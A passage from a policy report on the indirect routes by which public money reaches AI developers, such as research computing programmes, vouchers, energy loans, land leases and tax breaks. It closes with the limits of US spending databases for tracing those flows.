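The donors also benefit, because researchers learn to use their products and a gift tied to safety evaluations gives them outside testing. At the University of Michigan, a group looking for new energy storage materials has built its method on Nvidia's cloud, Azure and OpenAI's models, all supplied through NAIRR, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. When the credits run out, such a group may have to pay for the same services from its next grant.

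Companies can also earn money from NAIRR more directly. Some projects use CloudBank, a service that NSF funds to help academics use commercial clouds. One of these projects, at the University of Illinois, works on tools for deaf and hard-of-hearing people.

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years, under a cooperative agreement, to run NAIRR's operations centre. NSF's rules for the award bar the centre from buying or operating the hardware that researchers use, doing its own research, or holding competitions to fund computing suppliers. Most of the money will therefore go to staff, a web portal, training and user support, and very little can reach a developer.

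NSF is taking a similar approach with a $100 million programme for up to 10 state and regional computing hubs. NSF says it will pay for coordination and training, and expects universities, states, philanthropists and companies to contribute towards the computing itself.

Cost helps explain why NSF relies on contributions. Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said in FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* that the agency "will be priced out of" the most powerful systems and wants to give many researchers access to the level just below. NAIRR also had no permanent legal status in September 2026, although a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

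Large developers can contribute resources to NAIRR but cannot normally apply for its computing time. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* limits applications to US-based researchers and educators at universities, nonprofits, public bodies, and start-ups or small businesses that already hold federal grants. Each award supports a specific project for 12 months, and the company providing a resource may add its own conditions.

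### Genesis Mission partnerships

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI, by executive order in November 2025. In December the department announced memoranda of understanding with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and CoreWeave. These memoranda record an intention to work together but do not by themselves commit money.

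A laboratory and a company that want to share resources need a firmer agreement, usually a cooperative research and development agreement. The federal statute on these agreements lets a laboratory give a private partner staff time, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but no funds. A developer could therefore receive scientists' help and access to valuable data without any payment to it appearing in public spending records. The company often pays the laboratory.

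The Energy Department usually hires a university, a nonprofit or a company to run each of its laboratories, so the laboratory is usually an intermediary too. Developers have to apply for time on a laboratory's supercomputer. Outside users generally pay nothing if they publish their results, but must cover the full cost if they keep the results private. This makes it hard for a developer to train a commercial model in secret at public expense, but the developer can still use what it learns from the work it publishes.

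### Public computers in Europe and Britain

The European Union shares the cost of supercomputers with its member states through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. A 2024 regulation allowed EuroHPC to support "AI factories", which combine an AI supercomputer with technical help for the companies that use it. The EU pays up to half the cost of the machine, and the host country and its partners cover the rest. EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories by October 2025. Start-ups and other small and medium-sized companies can apply for free computing time, while larger companies generally have to pay.

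A size limit applies when a company asks for computing time, and the company may grow afterwards. Mistral, a French developer, was a few months old when it released its first model in 2023, and it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their resources. By September 2026 it was valued at more than €21 billion, according to Marchandon.

"AI gigafactories" are meant to be much larger, with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and private investors will provide most of the capital. The European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for them in February 2025. Under rules that EU governments adopted in January 2026, the EU can pay up to 17% of a gigafactory's capital costs, and the participating states must contribute at least as much. Small-company rules would not keep out a large developer, which could join the consortium that builds a gigafactory or become its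 main customer, so limits on foreign control matter more here.

The UK funds universities to host its public AI computers, which together form the AI Research Resource. The largest, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost about £225 million. Researchers and small companies can apply for free computing time. In July 2025 the government promised to expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030. The money has mostly gone to the American companies that supplied the equipment. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Isambard-AI with more than 5,000 Nvidia chips.

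### Computing vouchers

A public computer gives a company hours on a particular machine, while a computing voucher pays part of its bill with a cloud provider of its choice. Canada's version of the voucher is the AI Compute Access Fund, which reimburses companies after they have paid their bills. According to ISED's *Program Guide* (2025), it is open to Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees that develop AI products and already have revenue or significant investment. It covers up to two-thirds of the cost of computing in Canada and up to half of the cost elsewhere. Eligible costs must be between C$100,000 and C$5 million, so a company can receive at most about C$3.3 million.

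The Logic reported that the fund began with C$300 million and that the government plans to add C$700 million. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the first awards in May 2026, which gave 44 companies a total of C$66 million, an average of C$1.5 million each. The money is again awarded through contribution agreements, and whether a company must repay it depends on the project's expected benefits to Canada.

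Chinese cities issue vouchers that help companies pay for computing and AI models. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of computing vouchers and 300 million yuan of "model vouchers", which reduce the cost of using another company's AI model. Shenzhen provides up to 500 million yuan of vouchers a year, covering up to 60% of a start-up's costs. Computing vouchers can bring revenue to companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, which sell cloud services and train their own models. Model vouchers reach developers more directly, because the small companies that receive them spend them on the models themselves.

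Voucher money for computing usually goes to large cloud providers, because few small companies can buy thousands of expensive chips and run them in a suitable building. But who gains from a voucher depends on what the company receiving it would have done otherwise. Suppose a Canadian start-up buys C$900,000 of computing from a US cloud provider's data centre in Montreal. ISED refunds C$600,000 and the start-up pays the remaining C$300,000.

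| What the start-up would have spent without the fund | Start-up's saving | Cloud provider's extra sales |
|---|---|---|
| C$900,000 | C$600,000 | C$0 |
| C$600,000 | C$300,000 | C$300,000 |
| C$300,000 | C$0 | C$600,000 |

The cloud provider receives C$900,000 in every case, but in the top row it would have received the same amount without the fund. The table assumes that prices stay the same, but providers may charge more when chips are scarce and subsidised customers compete for the same capacity. Late in 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that "the clouds are sold out". In such a market, part of the start-up's saving goes to the provider through higher prices.

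Canada's programme rules do little to keep the money away from large companies. A company cannot claim for computing that it or one of its subsidiaries supplies, but its customers can. From April 2027 the fund will no longer cover computing outside Canada, but a multinational counts as a Canadian provider if it has a company registered in Canada and keeps the infrastructure and data there. A start-up could comply by moving its work from an American provider's data centre in Virginia to the same provider's data centre in Quebec.

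Canada's 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by The Logic, said that small and medium-sized firms had "no affordable domestic option" and were "sending Canadian dollars offshore". This is a judgement about where the money goes and doesn't measure how much each provider receives.

The published award data do not show how much of the money goes to each cloud provider. The May announcement gives British Columbia's share of the awards and lists the industries that will benefit, but has no figures by provider. An individual record, such as the one for ISED's C$663,907 award to the Toronto company OneCup, names the small company as the recipient. ISED is well placed to calculate the amounts by provider, because companies must report where they incurred their costs and can claim only for bills they have already paid.

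## Loans, equity stakes and tax relief for the companies around a developer

Developers buy most of their electricity, buildings and chips from other companies, and governments help those companies with cheap loans, guarantees, land, tax relief and share purchases. The developer takes part in such a deal as a customer or tenant, if at all, and any benefit reaches it through the price it pays.

### What a cheap loan is worth

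The grant equivalent of a loan is the cash gift that would be worth as much to the borrower. To calculate it, take the sum lent and subtract the value today of all the repayments, discounted at the interest rate a private lender would have charged:

grant equivalent = L − Σ Pₜ / (1 + m)ᵗ

Here L is the sum lent, Pₜ is the payment in year t, and m is the market interest rate.

If a government lends $1 billion over 20 years at 5% when private lenders charge 7%, level payments come to about $80 million a year. A private lender would have lent only about $850 million in return for those payments, so the borrower has received a subsidy worth about $150 million.

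The fee the government charges for a loan guarantee reduces the subsidy. If the guarantee lowers a bank's rate from 7% to 5.5% and the government charges 0.5% a year, the borrower pays 6% in total and the subsidy is worth about $76 million.

The market rate is the weak point of this calculation because it has to be estimated for a loan that was never made. If the true market rate in the first example were 6%, the gift would fall from $150 million to $80 million. If no private lender would have made the loan at any interest rate, the gift could be nearly as large as the loan.

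Under US budget law, the recorded cost of a federal loan is the amount the government expects to lose on it, calculated using the Treasury's borrowing rates. A loan to a strong company at slightly above those rates therefore costs almost nothing on paper. POWER magazine reported that the Energy Department's loan office had more than $289 billion of lending authority in January 2026, although Congress had recently added just $1 billion for subsidy costs and administration. The low recorded cost of such loans helps explain the difference.

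### Who keeps the saving

Suppose the borrower in the $1 billion example builds a data centre and leases it to a developer for 20 years. At 7% it would have paid its lender $94.4 million a year, so the cheap loan saves it about $14.2 million annually. How the borrower and the developer share that saving depends on the rent.

| How the parties set the rent | Annual cut in rent | Owner's share of the gift | Developer's share of the gift |
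|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate for similar space | $0 | $150 million | $0 |
| Owner's savings split equally | $7.1 million | $75 million | $75 million |
| Owner's costs plus a fixed margin | $14.2 million | $0 | $150 million |

When public loans or tax relief lower a power company's costs, the company keeps the saving if its electricity contract sets a fixed price per megawatt-hour, but passes it on to the buyer if the price follows the plant's costs.

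If a developer and a data-centre owner agree a price before the owner gets a public loan, the price will not reflect the loan unless they expected it or included a way to adjust the price later. Data-centre space has also been scarce, so owners have little reason to pass on the saving. But a developer can gain without a lower price if nobody would have built the data centre without public credit, because it gets capacity it could not otherwise have rented. The loan's grant equivalent doesn't measure that gain.

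### Loans for nuclear power

In November 2025 the Energy Department agreed to lend Constellation Energy up to $1 billion to restart an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The department's description of the loan, *EDF Project*, lists "powering data centers" among its purposes. Constellation pays 0.375 percentage points more in interest than the Treasury does on debt of similar length and must repay the loan by November 2055, according to Utility Dive. The company expects the restart to cost about $1.6 billion.

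Microsoft has committed to buying all of the reactor's electricity for 20 years. It uses its data centres to run its own products and to sell computing to OpenAI, so a frontier developer may be three steps away from the public loan.

The loan is probably worth much less than its size suggests. The interest rate Constellation would otherwise have paid is not public, but suppose investors would have charged 6% and the government charges 5%. Over 30 years, Constellation would save $7.6 million a year, worth about $105 million in present value. A reactor of this size running 93% of the time produces about 6.8 million megawatt-hours a year, so the saving is roughly $1.10 per megawatt-hour. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimated that Microsoft might be paying $110 to $115 per megawatt-hour, according to De Chant (2025), in *Trump DOE gives Microsoft partner $1B loan to restart Three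 Mile Island*. If Constellation passed on the entire saving, Microsoft's bill would fall by only about 1%.

Constellation probably keeps most of the loan's benefit, because Microsoft made its commitment in 2024, a year before the loan closed. The contract is secret, however, and could provide for sharing the benefit. The department stresses that Constellation's whole balance sheet backs the loan. This protects taxpayers but also suggests that Constellation could have borrowed the money elsewhere.

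In October 2026 the US Department of Energy conditionally offered Constellation a loan of up to $5 billion to increase the output of eight nuclear plants. Google and Amazon had already signed 20-year agreements that led the company to commit more than $7 billion to such work, according to BIC Magazine's *Constellation secures conditional DOE loan commitment of up to $5B*. UA.News' *US DOE commits $5 billion in loans to Constellation*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Google, Amazon or Meta had contracted for most or all of the extra power at seven of the eight plants.

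Constellation had customers before it got the loan, so the loan may add more to its profits than to the electricity supply. But Constellation has not made a final decision on every upgrade, and cheaper borrowing could lead it to go ahead with the ones it is unsure about.

Announcements of public funding don't always mention the customer. In October 2026 the Department of Energy offered the power company Vistra up to $4.2 billion for upgrades at three plants in Pennsylvania and Ohio. Meta had said in January that it would support the work at all three. The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B* noted that the department's announcement left this out.

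### Loans for whole utilities

The Energy Department's largest loans go to utilities that serve millions of customers. In February 2026 it closed a $26.5 billion package for two subsidiaries of Southern Company. Georgia Power gets $22.4 billion and Alabama Power just over $4 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOE gives $26.5 billion loan, largest ever, for energy projects*. The money will help pay for 5 gigawatts of new gas plants, work to extend the lives of nuclear plants, batteries, and more than 1,300 miles of power line and grid projects. The Treasury makes the loans and the department guarantees them.

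The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026) puts the interest saving at over $300 million a year, or about 1.1% of the sum lent. Its headline figure of more than $7 billion in customer savings appears to be that amount summed over about 24 years. If so, it overstates the benefit, because savings in later years are worth less today. At a 6% discount rate, $300 million a year for 24 years has a present value of about $3.8 billion.

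Data centres are a major reason these utilities are building, but the loans are hard to trace to a particular developer. A former department official told Latitude Media that it "doesn't really matter what it funds", because the money is "all blended together" inside the utility. Greg Beard, who runs the loan office, said his staff would review each project, including those linked to large data centres, to make sure it lowers customers' costs.

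Beard's review can stop a bad project, but it can't keep the interest savings separate from the rest of the utility's money. State regulators set a utility's rates to cover its costs, so they decide how the savings are shared. If data centres accounted for a fifth of Southern's regulated costs (an invented figure) and regulators divided the savings in proportion, data-centre owners would get about $60 million a year. A developer renting space or computing from those owners would get whatever part of that sum the owners passed on.

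In July 2026 the Department of Energy closed another loan, of up to $3.26 billion, to AEP Texas for roughly 2,800 miles of lines. According to the department's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026), the loan will save Texas households and businesses about $685 million. Walton's *DOE closes up to $3.26B loan to AEP Texas* (2026) reports that the utility has agreements supporting up to 41 gigawatts of possible new demand.

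### Federal land

The Energy Department is also offering land at former nuclear sites. In July 2026 it chose the investment firm Brookfield to build a $100 billion data-centre campus at a closed uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The department describes the project as "privately funded" in *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). It had required applicants to pay for building, running and dismantling their projects, according to POWER magazine's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*.

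A privately funded project can still receive public support through the terms of its land lease. The Department of Energy relied partly on the Hall Amendment, a 1993 law that lets it lease property it no longer needs for less than the market rent. The site also has power lines, water and fibre-optic connections that would take years to build elsewhere. When the department announced the project, Brookfield had not yet signed its lease or named a tenant.

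The department's nuclear security agency is at an earlier stage with a site in South Carolina. It picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre, but this was not a final award, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*.

A frontier developer, OpenAI, has committed to a third project, in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese group SoftBank, announced a 10-gigawatt campus there at another closed uranium plant. The project's gas plants are to get $33.3 billion of Japanese funding under a trade and investment agreement between the US and Japanese governments, according to AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants for former Ohio uranium* (2026). In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts of the campus for 20 years, and SB Energy will own the buildings.

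It is not yet clear whether OpenAI will get federal land. Forster (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that SB Energy's permit applications cover a little over 1,000 acres of private property around the old plant. The first buildings may therefore stand on land the government never owned.

### Tax relief and the companies that claim it

County officials in Pike County, Ohio, want to give the same campus a tax break. They invited public comment on terms, dated 18 November 2026, that would exempt each building from all property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In return, the county would receive $1.5 billion, assuming SB Energy builds all 17 planned buildings. That is an average of $5.9 million per building per year.

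The exemption is worth the normal tax minus these payments. Suppose each building were worth $1 billion and the normal tax were 1.5% of its value, both invented figures. The tax would be $15 million per building per year, and the exemption would save about $9.1 million of that, or $2.3 billion across the campus over 15 years.

SB Energy would get the exemption as the owner, but long data-centre leases often make the tenant pay the property tax on top of the rent. If OpenAI's lease does this, the exemption would lower OpenAI's costs directly. If the rent includes the tax, SB Energy would keep the saving unless the two companies agreed to share it. The county's definition of "the Company" covers tenants and operators as well as SB Energy, so OpenAI might also be able to claim relief itself.

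Sales tax on computing equipment can matter more than property tax. Brookfield expects about 70% of the $100 billion for Paducah to be spent on servers, chips and other equipment, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data center* (2026). Kentucky's sales tax is 6%, so exempting $70 billion of equipment would save the buyers $4.2 billion. They would save again whenever they replaced the chips. The buyer could be the developer, a cloud provider or a finance company that owns the chips and rents them out.

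Pike County wants SB Energy to guarantee $100 million to $150 million a year in local sales tax once all the buildings are running, even if Ohio exempts the project from the state's tax. The two sides had not agreed on the conditions.

Developers and cloud companies often claim such relief through a company formed for one project, so searching a subsidy register for the parent's name may turn up nothing. Lenders like this structure because it separates the project's debts from the parent's, and an unfamiliar name keeps landowners from raising their prices. In May 2018 officials in Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for Sharka LLC, a four-month-old company that turned out to belong to Google. Meta is building its Louisiana data centre through Laidley LLC, and xAI applied for permits for gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, through MZX Tech LLC.

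### Governments as shareholders

A government that buys a company's shares subsidises the company only if it pays more than the shares are worth. The US government paid less than that for its stake in the chip maker Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 433.3 million new Intel shares, just under 10% of the company, for $20.47 each. It paid the $8.9 billion with money it had already awarded to Intel, mostly grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories.

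The government's shares were worth about $10.7 billion at Intel's closing price of $24.80 on the day of the announcement. Intel had expected to receive the $8.9 billion without giving up any shares. In return for them, the government dropped its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. An AI developer gains from the deal only if a stronger Intel leads to cheaper or more plentiful chips, so this is about the most distant form of support in this section.

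Public investors in Europe and China have bought shares in the developers themselves. In September 2025, Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, took part in Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round, led by the Dutch company ASML. If Bpifrance paid the same price as the private investors, Mistral received little or no subsidy, although a public bank's backing may have reassured other investors. Canada's planned investment in Cohere is harder to value because Cohere promised jobs and a Canadian headquarters in return, which an ordinary investor would not have asked for.

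In China, much of this money comes from cities. In March 2025, investors owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models. City investors generally hope a company will open offices and hire people locally, so they may accept a lower return than a private fund would.

Zhipu and its rival MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The accounting standards used in their listing documents require them to disclose the government grants they have recorded, but the grants figure does not cover all state support. When a city fund buys shares, the company records new capital, and when a small business spends a Shanghai model voucher on MiniMax's models, MiniMax records an ordinary sale.

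### The dispute over a federal backstop

A backstop is a promise to cover losses if a borrower cannot pay. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government could "backstop" investment in the company's data centres. Friar soon wrote that the word had "muddied" the point, and chief executive Sam Altman said that the government should not rescue OpenAI if it failed. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that other developers would replace any that failed.

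FedScoop's *Warren wants Trump White House to promise it won't bail out OpenAI* reported that OpenAI had written to the White House asking for help with the AI supply chain, including through a tax credit for chip manufacturing. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused OpenAI of possibly entangling itself with the government and the economy on purpose, so that Washington would have to step in.

Altman's denial and the letter are consistent, because OpenAI could refuse a guarantee for itself and still want help for its suppliers. But Warren was right to connect them, since a supplier's cheap loan or tax credit can lower a developer's costs. The accusation of a deliberate strategy is much weaker, because any company that borrows and spends on this scale becomes hard for the government to let fail, whatever the company intends.

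Supporters of public credit can reasonably argue that the government borrows more cheaply than any company, and that power plants and transmission lines will still be useful if a particular developer disappears. Officials who believe national security requires more AI capacity may want to build more than private lenders will finance, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright justifies his department's projects as a way to win "the AI race". Fees can also cover expected losses. Georgia Power and its partners received about $12 billion in federal loan support for a nuclear plant before the AI boom.

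The main objection is that investors keep the profits if AI pays off, while taxpayers share the losses if it doesn't. Lenders with a government guarantee also have less reason to check whether a data centre will find paying tenants. Congress can approve a lot of risk with little debate because a guarantee costs little on paper until the borrower defaults.

Opponents in Congress have concentrated on possible bailouts. On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a House resolution against bailing out AI companies or the financial institutions exposed to them. Failing companies would go through bankruptcy instead (Luckey 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). The draft (Casar 2026) rules out "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" for companies facing insolvency because of stress in the AI market. In November, Political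 Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that Senator Schiff planned a similar Senate measure.

Such a resolution is not binding, and a later Congress might intervene anyway, because the pressure to do so would grow with the damage a collapse would cause. By Casar's own figures, AI-related shares produced as much as 75% of the S&P 500's returns after October 2022, and one AI company's market value equals about 16% of US economic output. The wording also would not cover the deals described above, because Constellation, Southern and SB Energy are not asking for help with insolvency.

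In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis and Matthew Scherer think the rescue has already begun in another form. They use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser regulation and tax relief. Their main example is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which speeds up federal permits. The Senate passed it 62–33 on 19 November 2026 and the House passed it 249–176. As of early December, President Trump had not yet signed it but had said he would.

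This is a very loose use of the word "bailout". The act also speeds up pipelines, renewable energy and power lines, and one of its sections makes large data centres pay the full added cost of supplying them with electricity, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026). Their complaint about the Securities and Exchange Commission is more serious. They write that in the summer of 2026 the agency signalled it would exempt some data-centre debt from key rules, making risky debt easier to package and sell. If that debt spreads through the financial system, a wave of defaults would hurt many more institutions and make an overt rescue harder to refuse.

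For now, the main risk to taxpayers from the Energy Department's loans is that power companies won't repay them, so taxpayers are exposed to developers only indirectly. Constellation would still have to repay its loan if Microsoft stopped paying for Crane's electricity. If data centres never used the plants Georgia Power is building, the utility's other customers could end up paying for them before the Treasury lost anything.

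In Ohio, Nvidia has taken on part of the role that Friar suggested for the government. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and construction, and the campus that OpenAI leases will run on Nvidia's hardware. This weakens the case for a public guarantee, at least for projects that a rich supplier wants built. But Nvidia earns most of its money from the AI boom, so a slump that left OpenAI unable to pay its rent would probably hurt Nvidia too.

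## How governments record and trace the money

Measuring the public money that reaches a developer has to start with official records, which mostly list the organisations that governments pay directly. In the United States, the Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006 made agencies disclose their contracts, grants and loans on the website that became USAspending.gov. A 2014 law added payments and budget data. Other records cover what the first recipient does with the money and who owns that recipient.

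| US record | Who files it | Threshold | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract awards | The agency | $15,000 for most purchases | Classified contracts |
| First-tier subcontracts | The prime contractor | $40,000 | Lower tiers, general supplier agreements |
| Grant subawards | The university or other grant recipient | $30,000 | Purchases from ordinary suppliers |
| Single audits | Universities, nonprofits, state and local governments | $1 million of federal money spent in a year | For-profit companies |
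| Ownership statements | Companies that bid for federal contracts | Any bid that requires federal registration | Investors without control |

### Award data

When an agency signs an unclassified contract above the threshold, its staff enter the supplier, the price and a short description in a central database. The public searched these entries on FPDS.gov, the website of the Federal Procurement Data System, until 24 February 2026, when GSA closed the search page and moved it to SAM.gov, where companies register to sell to the government. According to GSA's guide, *Contract Awards in SAM.gov*, users now need an account to see results, and NASA's awards have not moved yet.

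The journalist Jack Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, objected to the login requirement and to new limits on automated downloads. The login is a minor nuisance for someone looking up one contract, but the download limits matter more because tracing a developer through its intermediaries can mean checking thousands of entries. *Anonymous access to Other Transaction Agreement summaries was just re-enabled* (Poulson, 2025) describes an earlier restriction, in which anonymous users lost access to those summaries in January 2025 and regained it the day after Poulson reported the change.

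The quality of the entries is uncertain. Only 36 of the 70 agencies that supplied contract data in 2023 certified that it was sound, according to FEDweek's *Much Data on Agency Procurements Missing or Incomplete, GAO Says*. Uncertified data may still be accurate, but outsiders have little way of knowing. FedScoop reported that none of the 24 largest agencies met all the requirements for reporting on data quality, and that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, partly blamed outdated guidance from the White House budget office.

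Some agencies are also missing from USAspending.gov. Jeff Arkin told a Senate committee in GAO's *Federal Information Transparency* (2026) that 49 of the 152 agencies in the government's 2022 accounts did not report to the site. More than 20 of the 49 were in the executive branch and together spent over $5 billion, though the law may not require all of them to report.

The Federal Communications Commission reported its $1 purchase of Claude under a OneGov deal, although the order was probably below the reporting threshold. Other agencies that accepted the $1 offers could lawfully have left their orders unreported.

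### Ceilings and obligations

An award usually has at least two values. The ceiling is the most the contract may pay, and the obligation is the sum the government has legally committed so far. A third figure, the outlay, is the money the government has paid.

A contract's ceiling can be far more than its obligation. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), a daily list of large awards, included a contract for aircraft electronics with a ceiling of $2.18 billion and an obligation of $8.8 million, or 0.4%. A Navy contract for up to $467 million had no obligation, because the Navy commits money only when it places an order. The same list included OpenAI's agreement, with a value of $200 million and an obligation of $1,999,998.

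The database entry for OpenAI's agreement lists a potential value of $1,999,999, not the announced $200 million. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the entry under the agreement's official number, shows that the department later extended the work from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the potential value by one dollar to reach that figure. A journalist who relies on the announcement will therefore report a value about 100 times larger than the one a researcher gets by adding up database entries.

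Of the two sources, only the announcement gave the ceiling, and such announcements may become rarer. Officials rewriting federal purchasing rules have proposed making public announcements of large awards optional, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* (2026). Those rules govern ordinary contracts, but if the Pentagon cut back its daily list in response, the public could also lose access to the ceilings of other transaction agreements.

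Contract ceilings also inflate totals. Agencies had obligated only about 8% of the $91.8 billion in possible AI spending that Denford and colleagues counted. Most of that possible spending is in contracts that set prices order by order, so agencies may never spend much of it. Adding up ceilings can also count the same money several times. For example, the Pentagon's June list has five builders competing for orders under one $25 million contract, which would appear as $125 million in a database that recorded the full ceiling for each builder.

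### Searching for the word "AI"

Denford and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, found their 1,743 contracts by searching descriptions for "AI" or "artificial intelligence". Contracting staff write those descriptions for their own purposes, often in a few words. The search would miss a general cloud contract through which an agency uses Claude, an office software contract that includes Gemini, or a targeting system with a language model inside, unless the description used one of those terms.

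A keyword search can also overcount AI spending. The Pentagon's June list includes a $22.8 million consulting contract, mostly for business data analysis, whose description mentions "Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning applications" near the end. A keyword search would count the whole $22.8 million as AI spending. Searching by industry code is no better for these deals, because the entry for OpenAI's agreement has no industry code.

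The raw Brookings count overstates growth because the periods it compares differ in length. It rose from 489 contracts in the previous period, which lasted about 20 months, to 1,743 in the latest, which lasted about 30. The count grew 3.6 times, but the monthly rate grew about 2.4 times, from roughly 24 contracts to 58. Some of that growth may come from officials now writing "AI" in descriptions where they once wrote "software" or "analytics".

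The Brookings figures are a reasonable guide to how much the Pentagon dominates, since it accounts for almost 99% of the possible spending and no plausible error would reverse that. They give very little indication of how much developers receive.

### Subcontracts

A prime contractor has to report its larger subcontracts, and these reports should show a developer that supplies a reseller or integrator. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for government purchasing, sets the rules in *52.204-10 Reporting Executive Compensation and First-Tier Subcontract Awards* (2020). The contractor must file by the end of the month after it signs the subcontract, giving the subcontractor's name, parent company and location, the amount, and a description of the work. It may not split a subcontract to stay below the reporting threshold, which the FAR's *4.1403 Contract clause* (2026)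 sets at $40,000. Contractors with a gross income below $300,000 do not have to report.

The reporting duty stops at the first tier. If a reseller buys Claude from a cloud provider, which then pays Anthropic, the reseller reports at most the cloud provider. Anthropic is on the second tier, so its name does not appear in the database.

Many first-tier deals also fall outside the clause, because it does not count every purchase as a subcontract. It excludes a contractor's supplier agreements, such as "long-term arrangements for materials or supplies that benefit multiple contracts", and agreements whose costs the contractor normally treats as general overhead. An integrator that buys model access under one agreement for all its customers, public and private, can argue that this exclusion applies, as can a reseller with a general distribution agreement.

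The contractor probably has the better argument. A government lawyer could object that model access is a service and not a "material" or a "supply", but the clause gives those words only as examples. If the contractor bought access for one specific government contract, it would have to report the purchase. A developer can therefore earn a lot through intermediaries and have no reported subcontracts, even if everyone follows the rules.

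The published clause still requires contractors to file on a website that GSA replaced in March 2025 with a new portal in SAM.gov. Since 17 February 2026, Pentagon contracting officers have used a rewritten version of this part of the FAR instead of the published one, under the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 4*. The rewrite keeps the definition of a first-tier subcontract but moves it to the start of the part, according to the Department of Homeland Security.

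A more important change would affect nearly all AI purchases. In June 2026 the council that writes the FAR proposed to exclude commercial acquisitions from the clause, according to the Federal Register's *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026). A commercial acquisition is a purchase of something the supplier also sells to the public, such as a chatbot subscription. Under the proposal, a reseller of such subscriptions would have nothing to report, even if it bought them for a single agency.

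The council wants to remove paperwork that no statute requires and that does little for good purchasing, according to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026). For AI models, the public would lose little, since the existing reports reveal so little about developers. But the exemption would make that lack of information much harder to fix later.

Contractors and grant recipients report their subawards unreliably. GAO estimated that about 70% of larger awards under two federal programmes for small-business research involve at least one subcontractor or consultant, but only 10% of the awards it reviewed had any subaward data on USAspending.gov. Some of the missing subawards were presumably too small to report. GAO also found a grant subaward recorded as $1 quintillion, and five others recorded as larger than the US economy. GSA has since added automatic checks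 for such errors to the new portal.

The checks did not remove some false entries. In March 2026 Poulson reported that two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI were still in the official databases. The security researcher Ronald Lovelace had planted them to expose a weakness and reported the weakness to GSA's inspector general in mid-2025. Lovelace told Poulson that the entries could have been for any amount. Poulson had earlier found a fake $1 billion subaward from Palantir to itself, whose description named a homeless shelter. Officials later removed it.

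The fake subawards to OpenAI are too small to distort any total, but they show that a name and an amount in the subaward data do not prove that money changed hands. A researcher should therefore confirm any surprising entry with one of the parties.

A university reports a subaward when it passes part of a grant to a subrecipient, but it normally reports nothing when it spends $200,000 of the grant on cloud computing or model credits.

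### Other transaction agreements and classified work

Agencies report other transaction agreements inconsistently on USAspending.gov, according to GAO. Poulson describes these agreements as exempt from disclosure on the site, but GAO says the 2006 law neither lists them among the awards that agencies must report nor excludes them. The White House budget office told GAO that agencies should report each agreement according to whether it looks more like a contract or a grant. The Treasury, which runs the site, said agencies should not report them at all.

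Poulson is right about the effect, at least for the Pentagon. GAO found that $77.5 billion in Defense Department agreements from fiscal years 2021 to 2025 appeared in SAM.gov but not in USAspending.gov. That is more than ten times the $7.2 billion of AI obligations in the Brookings count, although most of that money had nothing to do with AI developers. GAO asked Congress in 2023 to require agencies to report the agreements, and *H. R. 2069* (2025), a House bill, would do so.

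SAM.gov does not solve the tracing problem either. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Pentagon fails to track important information about how well these agreements work, and warns that the government has less oversight of costs under them than under standard contracts.

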